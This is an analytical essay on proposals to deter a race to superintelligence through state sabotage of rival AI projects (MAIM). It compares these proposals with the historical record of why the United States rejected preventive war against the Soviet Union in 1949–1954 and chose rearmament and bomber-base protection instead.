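Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM attacks would reliably stop a project, because its owner could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Mazarr, summarising an essay he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

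Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also question whether the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives up its AI project in response to a threat loses about as much as it would in an attack, so it may as well carry on and hope that the attack either never comes or fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money and time on defences, which slows it down. The threat can also push it away from the riskiest methods, especially a recursion, and towards safer ones that nobody threatens to attack. This partly answers Rehman and his co-authors, because a state that can continue with a less dangerous project has something to lose by provoking an attack.

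The value of a delay depends on the size of the rival's lead. If a country is six months behind, an attack that delays its rival by six months might let it catch up. The country would gain much less if the rival rebuilt in safer places and it had to strike again, at greater risk and with less chance of surprise. Stealing the rival's model might close the same gap without destroying anything. The case for sabotage is therefore strongest for a single, well-timed attack on a project that depends on a few sites, and it weakens as AI development spreads out.

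### Where would a state draw the line?

Progress in AI comes in small steps, unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. If each advance is only slightly more worrying than the last, China has no obvious point at which to act against an American project. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line and argue that red lines need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold.

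The proposed line may be hard to see in practice. Hendrycks and Khoja define a recursion as fully autonomous research, not research in which AI assists people. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that AI agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering and that the early stages of a self-reinforcing process are arguably visible. A foreign intelligence service would have to tell when people no longer played an important part in the research. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues more generally that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM assumes.

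Analysts also disagree about how much time rivals would have to respond. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research organisation, has argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would be too little. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections run from months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if necessary. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr think that the uncertainty itself would be dangerous, and fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could prevent the attack, so its rivals would grow more suspicious and might strike too soon.

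Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defence of their proposals for inspections and regular talks. But in making it, they concede that states might attack by mistake, and a policy that makes such attacks more acceptable could make the mistakes more common.

### Would a nuclear power risk it?

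Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem for the credibility of MAIM. They point to the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data centre would probably be more dangerous. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination through AI to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could make the choice harder by promising massive retaliation, hardening its AI projects and hiding their progress, though Wildeford and Delaney admit that this would also be risky.

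The defenders of MAIM have several partial answers. A state can start at the bottom of the ladder, with quiet interference that is unlikely to cause a war. The prospect of sabotage can discourage a project even if the victim does not know who is responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power. They expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes, just as norms changed to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

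These answers work better for the lower rungs than for the upper ones. The example of American nuclear threats even counts against MAIM here, because if vague threats of nuclear retaliation have helped to protect the American power grid from cyberattack, they might also protect the power plants that supply American data centres. A threatened state could probably spy and sabotage in secret without much fear of nuclear war. If that was not enough, it would have to move on to attacks that nuclear weapons may deter, and it would have reason to do so only if the AI project looked worse than the likely response.

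### How likely a preventive attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Burdette and Demelash (2025) try to judge how strong the pressure to attack would be. They consider three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

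A later version, published by RAND as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables of its framework in *Import AI 430*. The first three are how leaders expect the balance of power to shift, how well the various ways of preventing the shift would work, and what drawbacks they would have. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, which includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without fighting.

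The finding about monopolies suggests that the state that fears disarmament is not the more likely attacker, because such a state is normally trying to prevent a monopoly rather than keep one. The reason may be that a state that already had AGI would know what it could do and might have better means of attack, while a state without it would have to risk war over a capability that did not yet exist. The state with the monopoly would be in something like the American position in 1949, strong for the moment but expecting to lose its advantage. The state trying to stop it would be closer to the Soviet or Chinese position.

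Leaders' beliefs about AGI could considerably change the odds of an attack. According to the passages that Clark quotes, the pressure to attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. On the same account, they might then risk war, but only if they also thought that the shift would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, and that force could prevent it without leading to general war. The last condition is especially hard to meet when the rival has nuclear weapons. The RAND researchers recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres to make an attack less tempting, but Hendrycks and colleagues would see the same measures as a provocation.

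Clark's conclusion about public debate is that officials who understand how powerful AI may become can better prepare for it but may also be more willing to attack. A RAND abstract reposted as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about what AGI will bring could either increase the pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

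Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers not to believe in superintelligence, which may keep them from attacking for now. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. Hendrycks and Khoja counter that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them. Both can be right, because agencies may prepare an attack that their political leaders would refuse to order. If the leaders changed their minds, the means of attack would already be in place.

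Rendall and colleagues think advanced AI could make attack the better choice. The United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's leading AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion. An AI race could also make war over Taiwan more likely, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China and the United States already dispute its status. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging their rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

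Attacks on data centres would be the most direct evidence for the view that states will choose force, but only if the attacker wanted to stop what the enemy's AI might do later. Armies bomb power stations and communications to weaken an enemy in a war already under way, and they might hit a data centre for the same reason. That would show that data centres are vulnerable, but it would not support the case for preventive attack. Covert sabotage would be closer to what MAIM describes, but outsiders might never learn of it, and the victim might mistake it for a failed training run.

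## Why the United States did not start a preventive war, 1949–1954

Burdette and Demelash think a preventive war is more likely when a state's monopoly is ending, and the United States was close to that position from 1949 to 1954. After the Soviet nuclear test of 29 August 1949, American officials considered several times whether to fight while they were still well ahead, but they decided against it in every statement of national policy that addressed the question. Their reasons changed, and the most important military one, a shortage of bombs, had largely gone by 1954.

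### Forecasts of the Soviet arsenal

American intelligence agencies began studying the consequences of the Soviet atomic test in October 1949 but could not agree on them. In 1950 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave up on a common text and issued its own, *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb*. The CIA attached dissents from the intelligence staffs of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force, which also disagreed with one another.

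The CIA's analysts expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 Nagasaki-size bombs during 1953, and 200 between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. The higher figure worried them because preliminary American estimates suggested that 200 bombs on the right targets might knock the United States out of a war. According to the military services, as few as 10 to 50 could delay or weaken American atomic retaliation, and 50 to 125 could prevent its immediate launch.

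These forecasts were uncertain. Nobody had worked out how many bombs the Soviet Union would need to build to land 200 on their targets. Its bomber was a copy of the American B-29, and the analysts doubted that it could get through an alert defence. They also saw no firm basis for assuming that Moscow intended to start a war with a stronger United States. But readers could use the estimate to set a date for the end of American safety, and 1954 soon became that date.

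Both sides of the later argument could have found support in the CIA's work. The analysts thought the greatest danger would come if Soviet leaders believed a surprise attack could eliminate American retaliation, and expected this belief to become less likely as the United States improved its air defences and made its retaliatory bases and equipment harder to destroy. This was an argument for investing in the deterrent's survival, and the CIA made it within months of the Soviet test. The analysts also wrote that the Soviet regime might be unusually vulnerable to atomic attack, because Moscow controlled everything, and that losing the capital might lead to "complete disintegration and revolution". They offered this as a reason for Soviet leaders to be cautious, but an American who favoured war could have taken it as a reason to expect a quick victory.

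### NSC 68 on war as a course of action

On 31 January 1950 President Truman asked for a re-examination of American objectives "in peace and war" in light of the Soviet bomb, as the *NSC-68* chapter of Nitze's biography recounts. He had just decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb. In the resulting strategy paper, *NSC-68*, Nitze and his colleagues compared four courses: continuing existing policies, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of political, economic and military strength.

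NSC 68 set out the case for war before rejecting it. Supporters of war argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the West and avoided open fighting only because that suited it. Some added that the democracies would never mobilise properly without the shock of a war. NSC 68 called this "a powerful argument in the light of history" and did not refute it, but stated that the considerations against war were so compelling that the free world had to prove it wrong.

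The drafters' first objection was military. In 1950 the United States could take the offensive only with atomic weapons. They thought that an atomic attack would be a powerful blow but would not make the Kremlin surrender, and that Soviet forces could still occupy most or all of Eurasia. They expected a long war to follow and destroy the free institutions of Western Europe.

NSC 68 also raised objections that would apply even if the military outlook were better. A surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans", and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people would doubt that the war was just, and such doubt would be more common in Western Europe, especially after a Soviet occupation. It would be hard to build a satisfactory international order afterwards, and victory would bring the United States little closer to winning the ideological conflict.

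NSC 68 treats the moral objections to a preventive attack as important in their own right. It says that its considerations are "no less weighty because they are imponderable" and that they rule out an attack. "Imponderable" fits the moral and political objections much better than the military ones, which the paper had just presented as estimates. But much of the moral passage predicts how the public would react, and an official could accept that prediction without sharing the public's scruples.

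NSC 68 endorses preemption in the same paragraph that rejects preventive war. It allows an attack that is demonstrably a counter-attack to a blow "on its way or about to be delivered", and it calls for American forces to strike, if possible, before the Soviet blow lands. It also states that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force agreements on Moscow, which ruled out atomic ultimatums.

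### Matthews and Anderson

The argument for preventive war became public two months into the Korean War. On 25 August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in Boston that Americans should be willing to do whatever peace required, even "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech.

A week later the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, commandant of its Air War College, after a newspaper quoted him as saying he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic "nests" in a week if ordered to. The same day, Truman told the country in a broadcast that Americans did not believe in "aggressive or preventive war", which he called a weapon of dictators.

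Truman's public position matched the secret advice he had received in April, so it was probably not just for the allies' benefit. Anderson's suspension is good evidence of what Truman would let officers say in public, but weaker evidence of what they believed. Anderson ran the college that prepared Air Force officers for senior command, and Matthews kept his post until the following year. Gentile found that leaders had already been cryptic about preventive war, and after September 1950 they had another reason to be discreet.

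### Project Solarium and Eisenhower's memorandum

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and ordered a review of strategy toward the Soviet Union. *Solarium at 70* describes how three task forces worked for six weeks that summer in the basement of the National War College, each developing a policy the president had assigned it. Lay (1953), in *Memorandum to the National Security Council*, summarised their reports for the council, where the president discussed such questions with his senior officials.

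Task Force B addressed preventive war most directly. It thought that atomic weapons left the United States to choose mainly between a preventive war while its lead was wide and whatever policy would secure the longest possible peace. The summary then states, "Preventive war is rejected", without giving a reason. The group proposed drawing a line around the Soviet bloc and warning publicly that any military advance across it would mean general war.

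The other two groups took opposite views on whether time favoured the United States. Task Force C believed that time was working against it, because the Soviet Union would be able to deal a destructive blow within five years. The group wanted to break up the Soviet bloc through political, economic, covert and military pressure, and accepted a greater risk of general war, though it would not start one. Task Force A, led by the diplomat George Kennan, was instructed to assume that time could favour the West if the West stayed strong, so this was not a conclusion the group drew from the evidence.

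None of the three recommended preventive war, but Eisenhower had assigned their policies beforehand, and preventive war was not among them. The exercise therefore shows more about which options he wanted to explore than about what the participants would have proposed on their own.

Eisenhower went further in private. On 8 September 1953, a few weeks after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, he sent a memorandum to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. The State Department published it in the document collection *United States National Security Policy*. Eisenhower reasoned that to deter an attack, the United States would have to be ready at every moment to inflict greater losses than it could expect to suffer. But if the contest went on indefinitely, he thought, its cost would drive the country either to war or into some form of dictatorship. Americans would then have to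 consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at "the most propitious moment" they could choose.

This passage is the strongest piece of evidence that the idea of preventive war reached the highest level of government, because Eisenhower was the only person who could have ordered one. But the passage is conditional, and he did not write that the condition had been met or ask for a plan. He worried about the cost of staying ahead indefinitely. By this reasoning, hedging is an alternative to war only while a country can afford it.

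Task Force A had already told the council that its programme would cost roughly $40 billion a year and that the economy could support this for ten years or more. In October Eisenhower's administration adopted a new basic policy statement, NSC 162/2, which defined the problem as meeting the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the economy. In practice, Eisenhower responded to his worry by looking for a cheaper way to arm.

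### The arguments of 1954

In May 1954 Eisenhower received a paper from the Advance Study Group, a small planning team under the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It was much blunter than anything from the task forces. The historian David Alan Rosenberg wrote in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that the group wanted the United States to consider "deliberately precipitating war with the USSR in the near future", before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, objected that the proposal violated the principles on which the country rested.

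The study group did not speak for the Chiefs, whose own papers were more guarded. The official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1953-1954* (Watson 1998), describes a series of warnings beginning on 21 May. The Chiefs expected both sides to have "atomic plenty", meaning enough weapons to do critical damage, before 1959. They thought American superiority would matter less once that happened, and they wanted the government to use the remaining time. In June they advised against negotiating with Moscow until it changed its behaviour. In November they called for "dynamic and positive security measures" and a willingness to take certain risks, but did not specify the measures.

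Eisenhower told reporters in August that preventive war was "an impossibility today" and that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed it. He had received such a proposal three months earlier and had raised the possibility himself the previous September. His answer is therefore a poor guide to what he had considered, though he may well have decided against preventive war by then.

On 24 November the council tried to find out what the Chiefs had in mind. According to the National Security Council's 1954 record of the meeting, Dulles spoke first and said that the only general deterioration in the American position was the approaching nuclear balance. He asked how the United States could prevent it without going to war with the Soviet Union. He said that pressure on the edges of the Soviet bloc would not stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, and that if anything could, it would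 be action against Russia itself.

Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said later in the discussion that the Chiefs could guarantee success in a war before the Soviet Union reached atomic plenty but not afterwards. If the United States went on merely reacting to Communist moves, he expected a showdown by 1959 or 1960. Eisenhower grew impatient and asked where and how the policy was supposed to become more dynamic. Dulles guessed that the Chiefs really wanted to order the Soviets to free Czechoslovakia by a certain date "or else". He then returned to his earlier subject and said that action in Indochina or China could not prevent a nuclear balance, and that the Chiefs had not suggested anything that would. Radford said he could answer only in a negative way and began to talk about French North Africa.

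Dulles had identified the weakness in the middle position. Taking more risks in Asia or Eastern Europe while the United States was ahead would not slow Soviet bomb production. Only a war against the Soviet Union, an agreement with it, or a decision to live with its arsenal would deal with the threat itself.

In December 1954, the National Security Council's Planning Board wrote this reasoning into a draft policy, NSC 5440. The board saw no prospect of stopping the growth of Soviet nuclear capabilities except by mutual agreement or "large-scale military action". It judged that starting such action for this purpose was unacceptable to the United States and its major allies. It also wrote that the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war or acts ...".

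Brackets in the draft mark wording that some members disputed. They enclose sentences about giving up actions that others might regard as provocative, but not the rejection of preventive war. The State Department had pressed for this broader renunciation, while the Joint Chiefs complained that the draft lacked urgency about acting before American superiority disappeared. By the end of 1954, nobody was asking the council to adopt preventive war, and the disagreement was about how much risk to run.

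The National Security Council discussed the draft on 21 December 1954. According to its minutes, Dulles said that "of course we have ruled out preventive war", and Treasury Secretary George Humphrey called it "obviously out". When Humphrey suggested that India was not worth defending, Eisenhower answered that if India were lost, the West would also lose the Middle East, and the resulting situation would "necessitate resort to preventive war". He was arguing for aid to South Asia, not for an attack, but he could still imagine circumstances in which he would think such a war necessary, as he had in September 1953.

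Eisenhower approved the final version, NSC 5501, on 7 January 1955. As Watson quotes it, the document kept the rejection of preventive war word for word. The council dropped two of the disputed sentences on provocation, including a warning that Soviet leaders might start a war if they concluded that the United States was determined to start one.

### How much each reason mattered

The shortage of bombs mattered most at the beginning. In 1948 the Joint Chiefs had asked a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force to work out what an atomic offensive would achieve. The committee reported in May 1949, three months before the Soviet test. It assumed that bombers would strike all 70 Soviet cities in the current war plan and estimated the results:

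- up to 2.7 million people would die and another 4 million would be injured;
- Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40%;
- the Soviet government would not capitulate, and its hold on power would not weaken critically;
- Soviet armies would still be able to advance into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East.

Harmon's committee nevertheless supported using the bomb early if war came, because nothing else could do serious damage quickly. Its report therefore argued against expecting a quick victory, but not against atomic war itself. The Chiefs also assumed in their emergency war plan that victory would not be quick, and NSC 68 repeated this a year later. That assumption was hard to reconcile with the CIA's suggestion that the loss of Moscow might bring down the regime, and nobody could test either judgement.

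This was probably not the main reason for restraint. As the American arsenal grew, a preventive war became more attractive to some planners. The Advance Study Group made its proposal in 1954, and by then Radford could promise a victory that Harmon's committee had thought out of reach. But President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles were at least as firmly against the idea as Truman had been.

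Part of the explanation is that a war had also become more dangerous. The Planning Board judged in December 1954 that the Soviet Union could already devastate American allies and seriously damage the United States. The shortage of American bombs had been a reason not to attack in 1949, and by 1954 the growing Soviet stockpile was becoming another. For a year or two in between, neither obstacle may have been at its worst, and Eisenhower's memorandum dates from that time.

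The Soviet army was a more lasting obstacle. The Joint Chiefs judged in NSC 68 that, in a war in 1950, Soviet forces could immediately set out to overrun Western Europe, except perhaps Spain, Portugal and Scandinavia, and drive toward the oil of the Middle East (quoted in *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). More American bombs would not necessarily have prevented this. A preventive war would have immediately endangered the countries the United States most wanted to protect. In December 1954, Dulles still described the NATO area as the greatest single American asset.

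Allied opposition followed partly from the same danger, since Europeans would have suffered most from a war they had not chosen. Task Force B also noted that the United States depended on its overseas alliances for an important and "perhaps critical" part of its military capability, including bases. An attack that broke up the alliances could therefore have weakened the United States. American leaders were prepared to defy their allies to resist Soviet expansion, though not to start a war. In August 1954 the council had reserved the right to act alone, even with nuclear weapons, if that was clearly necessary to stop a Communist territorial gain.

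The effect of the moral objection is harder to judge. It appears in secret papers as well as in speeches, so it was not merely public relations, and Ridgway raised it with colleagues who had little use for pious phrases. But officials seldom relied on it alone. NSC 68 combines it with a military argument and a forecast of public opinion, and in NSC 5440 the board wrote only that attack was "not an acceptable course". Humphrey, who urged the council to be less idealistic in private, rejected aggressive policies because they would lose allies and were not worth the risk, reasons that could also persuade officials who felt no moral objection.

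The problem of what to do with a defeated Soviet Union comes up less often. NSC 68 uses its strongest language about it, the "appalling tasks" of restoring order after a successful attack, in its discussion of isolation, which imagines an attack after Soviet forces had occupied most of Eurasia for years. Its discussion of war in 1950 makes only a milder point about building a satisfactory order. Eisenhower seems to have cared more about the problem. In June 1954 he asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government.

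There were so many objections to preventive war that the documents cannot show which of them would have been enough alone. They do show that the United States continued to hold back after its shortage of bombs ended. The dangers to Europe and the alliance most likely explain this, and the moral objection probably made it easier to dismiss the idea without a detailed study.

### How close it came

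The historian Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (*International Security*, winter 1988–89) is the best-known account of this thinking. The title refers to the American nuclear lead. Trachtenberg argued that interest in preventive war was widespread and serious, particularly in the Air Force, and that historians had been wrong to attribute it to a few extremists. He also argued that fear of the shifting balance affected policy short of war. In the winter of 1950–51, before rearmament had produced much, American leaders felt weak and avoided a showdown with Moscow over Korea. By 1953 they had many more weapons and were more willing to escalate. *War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990) covers the question from 1945 to 1955.

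The contrary reading is that preventive war never came near to being policy. Watson's history is close to this view. In his account of NSC 5501, military action to eliminate the Communist threat was "out of the question", and the disputes were about negotiation, allies, budgets and limited wars. The policy papers support him. NSC 68, Task Force B and NSC 5440 all mention preventive war and reject it. Truman's government punished the general who advocated it in public, and the men who met with Eisenhower in December 1954 treated its rejection as too obvious to need an argument.

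These readings conflict less than they seem to, because Trachtenberg writes mainly about how officials thought and Watson about what they adopted. Anderson, the Advance Study Group and Eisenhower's memorandum are good evidence that influential people took preventive war seriously. There is no comparable evidence that the United States nearly decided to start one, such as a date, an approved plan or a divided vote in the council. Gentile's point about cryptic language is a reason for some caution, since records that officials wrote for one another may understate what they were willing to consider.

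The Chiefs' papers of 1954 are the hardest to classify. Robert Cutler, the president's national security assistant, thought that Radford wanted to take greater risks of war without trying to provoke one. That falls short of preventive war but shares its motive of forcing the issue while the balance is favourable. If Trachtenberg is right about Korea, this weaker form of preventive thinking influenced what the United States was willing to do. It would also have been more likely than a planned attack to lead to war, because a president could have accepted each step without ever deciding to fight the Soviet Union.

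### Rearmament as the alternative

Officials described rearmament as the alternative to war. NSC 68 called the build-up "the remaining course of action" after rejecting the other three. Nitze and his colleagues wanted to use the American lead to restrain Moscow while the West grew stronger. They foresaw a dangerous situation in 1954, and their immediate goal was to have that date "pushed into the future". The build-up was also their reply to those who thought that only a war could make democracies mobilise. The Korean War began two months after they finished the paper and supplied much of the shock that prompted mobilisation, so their view that democracies could mobilise without a war was never properly tested.

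But the build-up in NSC 68 went far beyond protecting a deterrent. It included larger conventional forces, aid to allies, higher taxes, civil defence, propaganda and covert operations to stir up revolt in Eastern Europe. It also included air defence, which would have helped to protect the bombers, but the main purpose of the build-up was to contain Soviet power and eventually push it back. The drafters would have wanted most of this even if American nuclear forces had been perfectly safe.

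By 1954 the rejection of preventive war was more closely connected with protecting the deterrent. The Planning Board expected the Soviet Union to be able to strike a crippling blow within about five years. It thought the United States would still be able to do equal or greater damage in return if it took "adequate measures to protect its effective retaliatory power". As long as Soviet leaders doubted that they could neutralise that power, even by surprise, the board saw little reason for them to start a general war. The document that set out this second-strike reasoning also rejected preventive war.

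Officials seem to have rejected preventive war for reasons other than the prospect of protecting the bombers. The order of the argument in NSC 68 and NSC 5440 suggests this, since both rule out war before setting out a strategy for building strength. Neither argues that war is unnecessary because the bombers can be made safe. NSC 68 rejects war because of the harm it would do and what it would fail to achieve, while NSC 5440 says only that attack would be unacceptable to the United States and its major allies. Protection gave officials a way to live with the decision, though Eisenhower feared that the decision might not hold if the expense became unbearable. The Planning Board's confidence also depended on bombers that, as studies of their bases were finding, a surprise attack might still destroy on the ground.

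## What the United States built instead

American officials who rejected preventive war said they would build up the country's strength instead. Most of the nuclear strength they bought between 1950 and 1954 was offensive: more and stronger weapons, and more aircraft to carry them. Measures to stop a surprise attack from destroying those aircraft on the ground came later, and in 1956 RAND analysts working for the Air Force still considered them badly inadequate.

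### More bombs and more bombers

The US Department of Energy (DOE 1993) gives yearly totals for the American stockpile. The aircraft belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range bomber force. Its commander, General Curtis LeMay, gave their numbers in a lecture at the National War College in January 1954, and his chief of staff returned the edited transcript to the college (Montgomery 1954).

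| Year | Nuclear weapons | Total yield (megatons) | SAC aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 4.2 | – |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.5 | 850 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.3 | 950 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50.0 | 1,225 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.8 | 1,744 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339.0 | about 2,005 (January) |

The stockpile grew tenfold in five years. The loss of the American monopoly does not explain all of this growth, because the stockpile had already nearly quadrupled, from 13 to 50 weapons, in the year before the Soviet test. LeMay's totals include tankers, fighters and reconnaissance planes. In January 1954 he had 835 bombers, about 90% of which could carry an atomic bomb.

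The jump in yield in 1954 came mainly from hydrogen bombs. Truman had ordered their development on 31 January 1950. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (2000), a committee of the secretaries of state and defense and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission had advised finding out whether such a weapon was feasible. Having a hydrogen bomb meant the United States would not fall behind if the Soviet Union built one, but it did not protect bombers on their runways.

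These weapons raised the number of people a war was expected to kill. Harmon's committee had expected an atomic offensive in 1949 to kill up to 2.7 million people. In 1955 the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, the Joint Chiefs' technical evaluators, put the deaths in the Soviet bloc at 60 million in its *Briefing of WSEG Report No. 12*. The group assumed that every bomber reached its target, which it admitted was unrealistic.

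Congress appropriated $14.2 billion for defence for fiscal year 1950, $47.3 billion for 1951 and $59.9 billion for 1952. This increase is weak evidence that the government was protecting its deterrent. Ojserkis, in *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, argues that Truman made the main decisions in the first three months of the Korean War, after trying in May 1950 to cut the military budget further, and that he worried most about Soviet superiority in conventional forces in Europe. Much of the money went to the Army, to new ships and to American divisions in Germany. *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody, 1995) also dates SAC's expansion from the Korean War.

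Some officials did think about survival early on. In late 1949 Stuart Symington, the secretary of the Air Force, wrote that the country needed a retaliatory force that could survive an initial atomic attack. But he mainly asked for a bigger Air Force, with 70 groups of aircraft instead of 48. In January 1954 SAC's home force was still concentrated on 31 bases.

### RAND's study of bomber bases

RAND began studying those bases in the summer of 1951, after questions from the Air Staff, and finished the first phase in 1953. The full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266), followed in April 1954. In it, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) examined the force the Air Force planned to have in 1956.

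Most of that force would consist of about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers, including reconnaissance versions. A B-47 could fly about 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refuelling, but the bases in the United States were at least 3,300 nautical miles from the main Soviet industrial targets. The Air Force therefore planned to move nearly all its medium bombers overseas when war began and fly them from there. The 1950 war plan, Offtackle, relied mainly on British bases, according to the National Security Archive.

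Bases close to the Soviet Union were also easy for Soviet bombers to reach. A third of the planned overseas operating bases were within range of Soviet light bombers, and all were within range of medium bombers. Five-sixths of the overseas bases were less than 100 miles from the sea, where radar coverage was poor. Aircraft at those bases would seldom have enough warning to escape. Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that a small number of atomic bombs could destroy most of the bombers that had survived an earlier attack on the United States.

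The bombers based in the United States were also vulnerable. If the Soviet Union assigned 120 bombs to SAC's American bases, an attack with too little warning could destroy 75 to 85% of the medium bombers. With adequate warning, most of the aircraft would have taken off and the loss would fall below 20%. Eighteen of the thirty home bases were near a coast or the Canadian border and could expect less than two hours' warning.

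An attack with 120 bombs was plausible by 1956, since the intelligence estimates in NSC 68 had projected that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs by mid-1954. It was less certain that Soviet crews could deliver them. But the difference between the two loss figures depended on American preparations as well as Soviet strength, so the Air Force could do something about it.

Wohlstetter and colleagues compared four ways of basing the bombers. They asked what it would cost each system to destroy the same Soviet industrial targets while Soviet bombers attacked SAC:

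1. **Forward bases overseas, with better defences.** Extra radar, fighters and shelters raised the cost of each bomber by 30% but lowered the cost of each surviving bomber by 35%. This system did fairly well if the Soviet Union used 30 bombs against it. If the Soviet Union used 120, it became about as expensive as flying from the United States with tankers.
2. **Overseas bases farther back.** These performed worst. The bombers needed expensive help to reach their targets and were still almost as exposed to atomic attack.
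3. **American bases, with refuelling in the air.** This made the bombers safer, but the tankers were very expensive. In one comparison, a campaign to destroy 80% of the targets cost 3.2 times as much as it did with refuelling on the ground.
4. **American bases, with refuelling stops overseas.** This was the best system. Near Soviet territory, a bomber would spend only two or three hours on the ground. Adding a refuelling base cost about 15% of what it took to buy and operate a B-47 wing in the United States for three years.

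The fourth system did best because it kept the bombers away from their bases when Soviet bombs were likely to fall, so attacking the bases with more or larger bombs would have gained the Soviet Union little. Other defenses were easier to counter. The Soviet Union could double the number of bombs if the Air Force doubled the number of operating bases, and it could use larger bombs if the Air Force spread aircraft around each airfield.

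Wohlstetter and colleagues applied the same reasoning at home, where they wanted more radar, skeleton crews standing by at poorly warned bases, and an evacuation order that would go out automatically when radar tracked enough unidentified aircraft. They were willing to set the threshold so low that false alarms would send the bombers up two or three times a year. They also wanted SAC to separate its evacuation plan from its plan for deploying to attack. Under the existing plan, crews with enough warning would load up and fly to their war bases overseas, so their response to a false alarm could have looked threatening in Moscow.

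R-266's stated aim was to find the bases that gave the most striking power, so it was not purely a study of how to protect a deterrent. Bombers that survived could fight a long campaign as well as retaliate. But the study also gave reasons to doubt that a disarming strike would work. If SAC could save most of its bombers by evacuating them, Soviet commanders could probably do the same. The United States also knew less and less about which Soviet airfields mattered.

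### What the Air Force adopted

By the time R-266 appeared, the Air Force had begun to change its plans. Wohlstetter and colleagues reported that since early 1954 the Air Force had intended to keep some medium-bomber wings in the United States and refuel them overseas. Most of the overseas sites already in the programme suited the new system, so the Air Force could keep them and change how it used them. RAND had briefed the Air Staff extensively by then and may have influenced the decision, though Wohlstetter and colleagues attributed the changes to the growing Soviet stockpile. The size and make-up of the bomber force hardly changed.

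These changes did not solve the problem. In September 1956, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* warned that a well-planned surprise attack could still prevent a sizeable retaliatory strike. The Soviet Union had by then tested megaton weapons and begun series production of better long-range bombers. RAND complained that defence programmes still put too little emphasis on protecting the strategic force, as opposed to enlarging it.

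RAND proposed about fifty measures, including better warning, faster evacuation, alternative airfields and shelters. It estimated that together they would cost about 5% of planned spending on SAC and its defence, and that the government could start on those that would take longest for less than $60 million. RAND took no position on how many bombers the country should have, and recommended spending the same share on protection whatever the budget. If the estimate was roughly right, cost does not explain why the government had not already bought most of this protection.

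The danger was easy to underestimate because some high-level war games had shown SAC surviving a Soviet attack and devastating the Soviet Union in return. RAND objected that the organisers usually assumed some warning, when a sensible enemy would try to go around the radar. Several other studies had reached conclusions closer to RAND's, which makes RAND's view harder to dismiss as one group's opinion.

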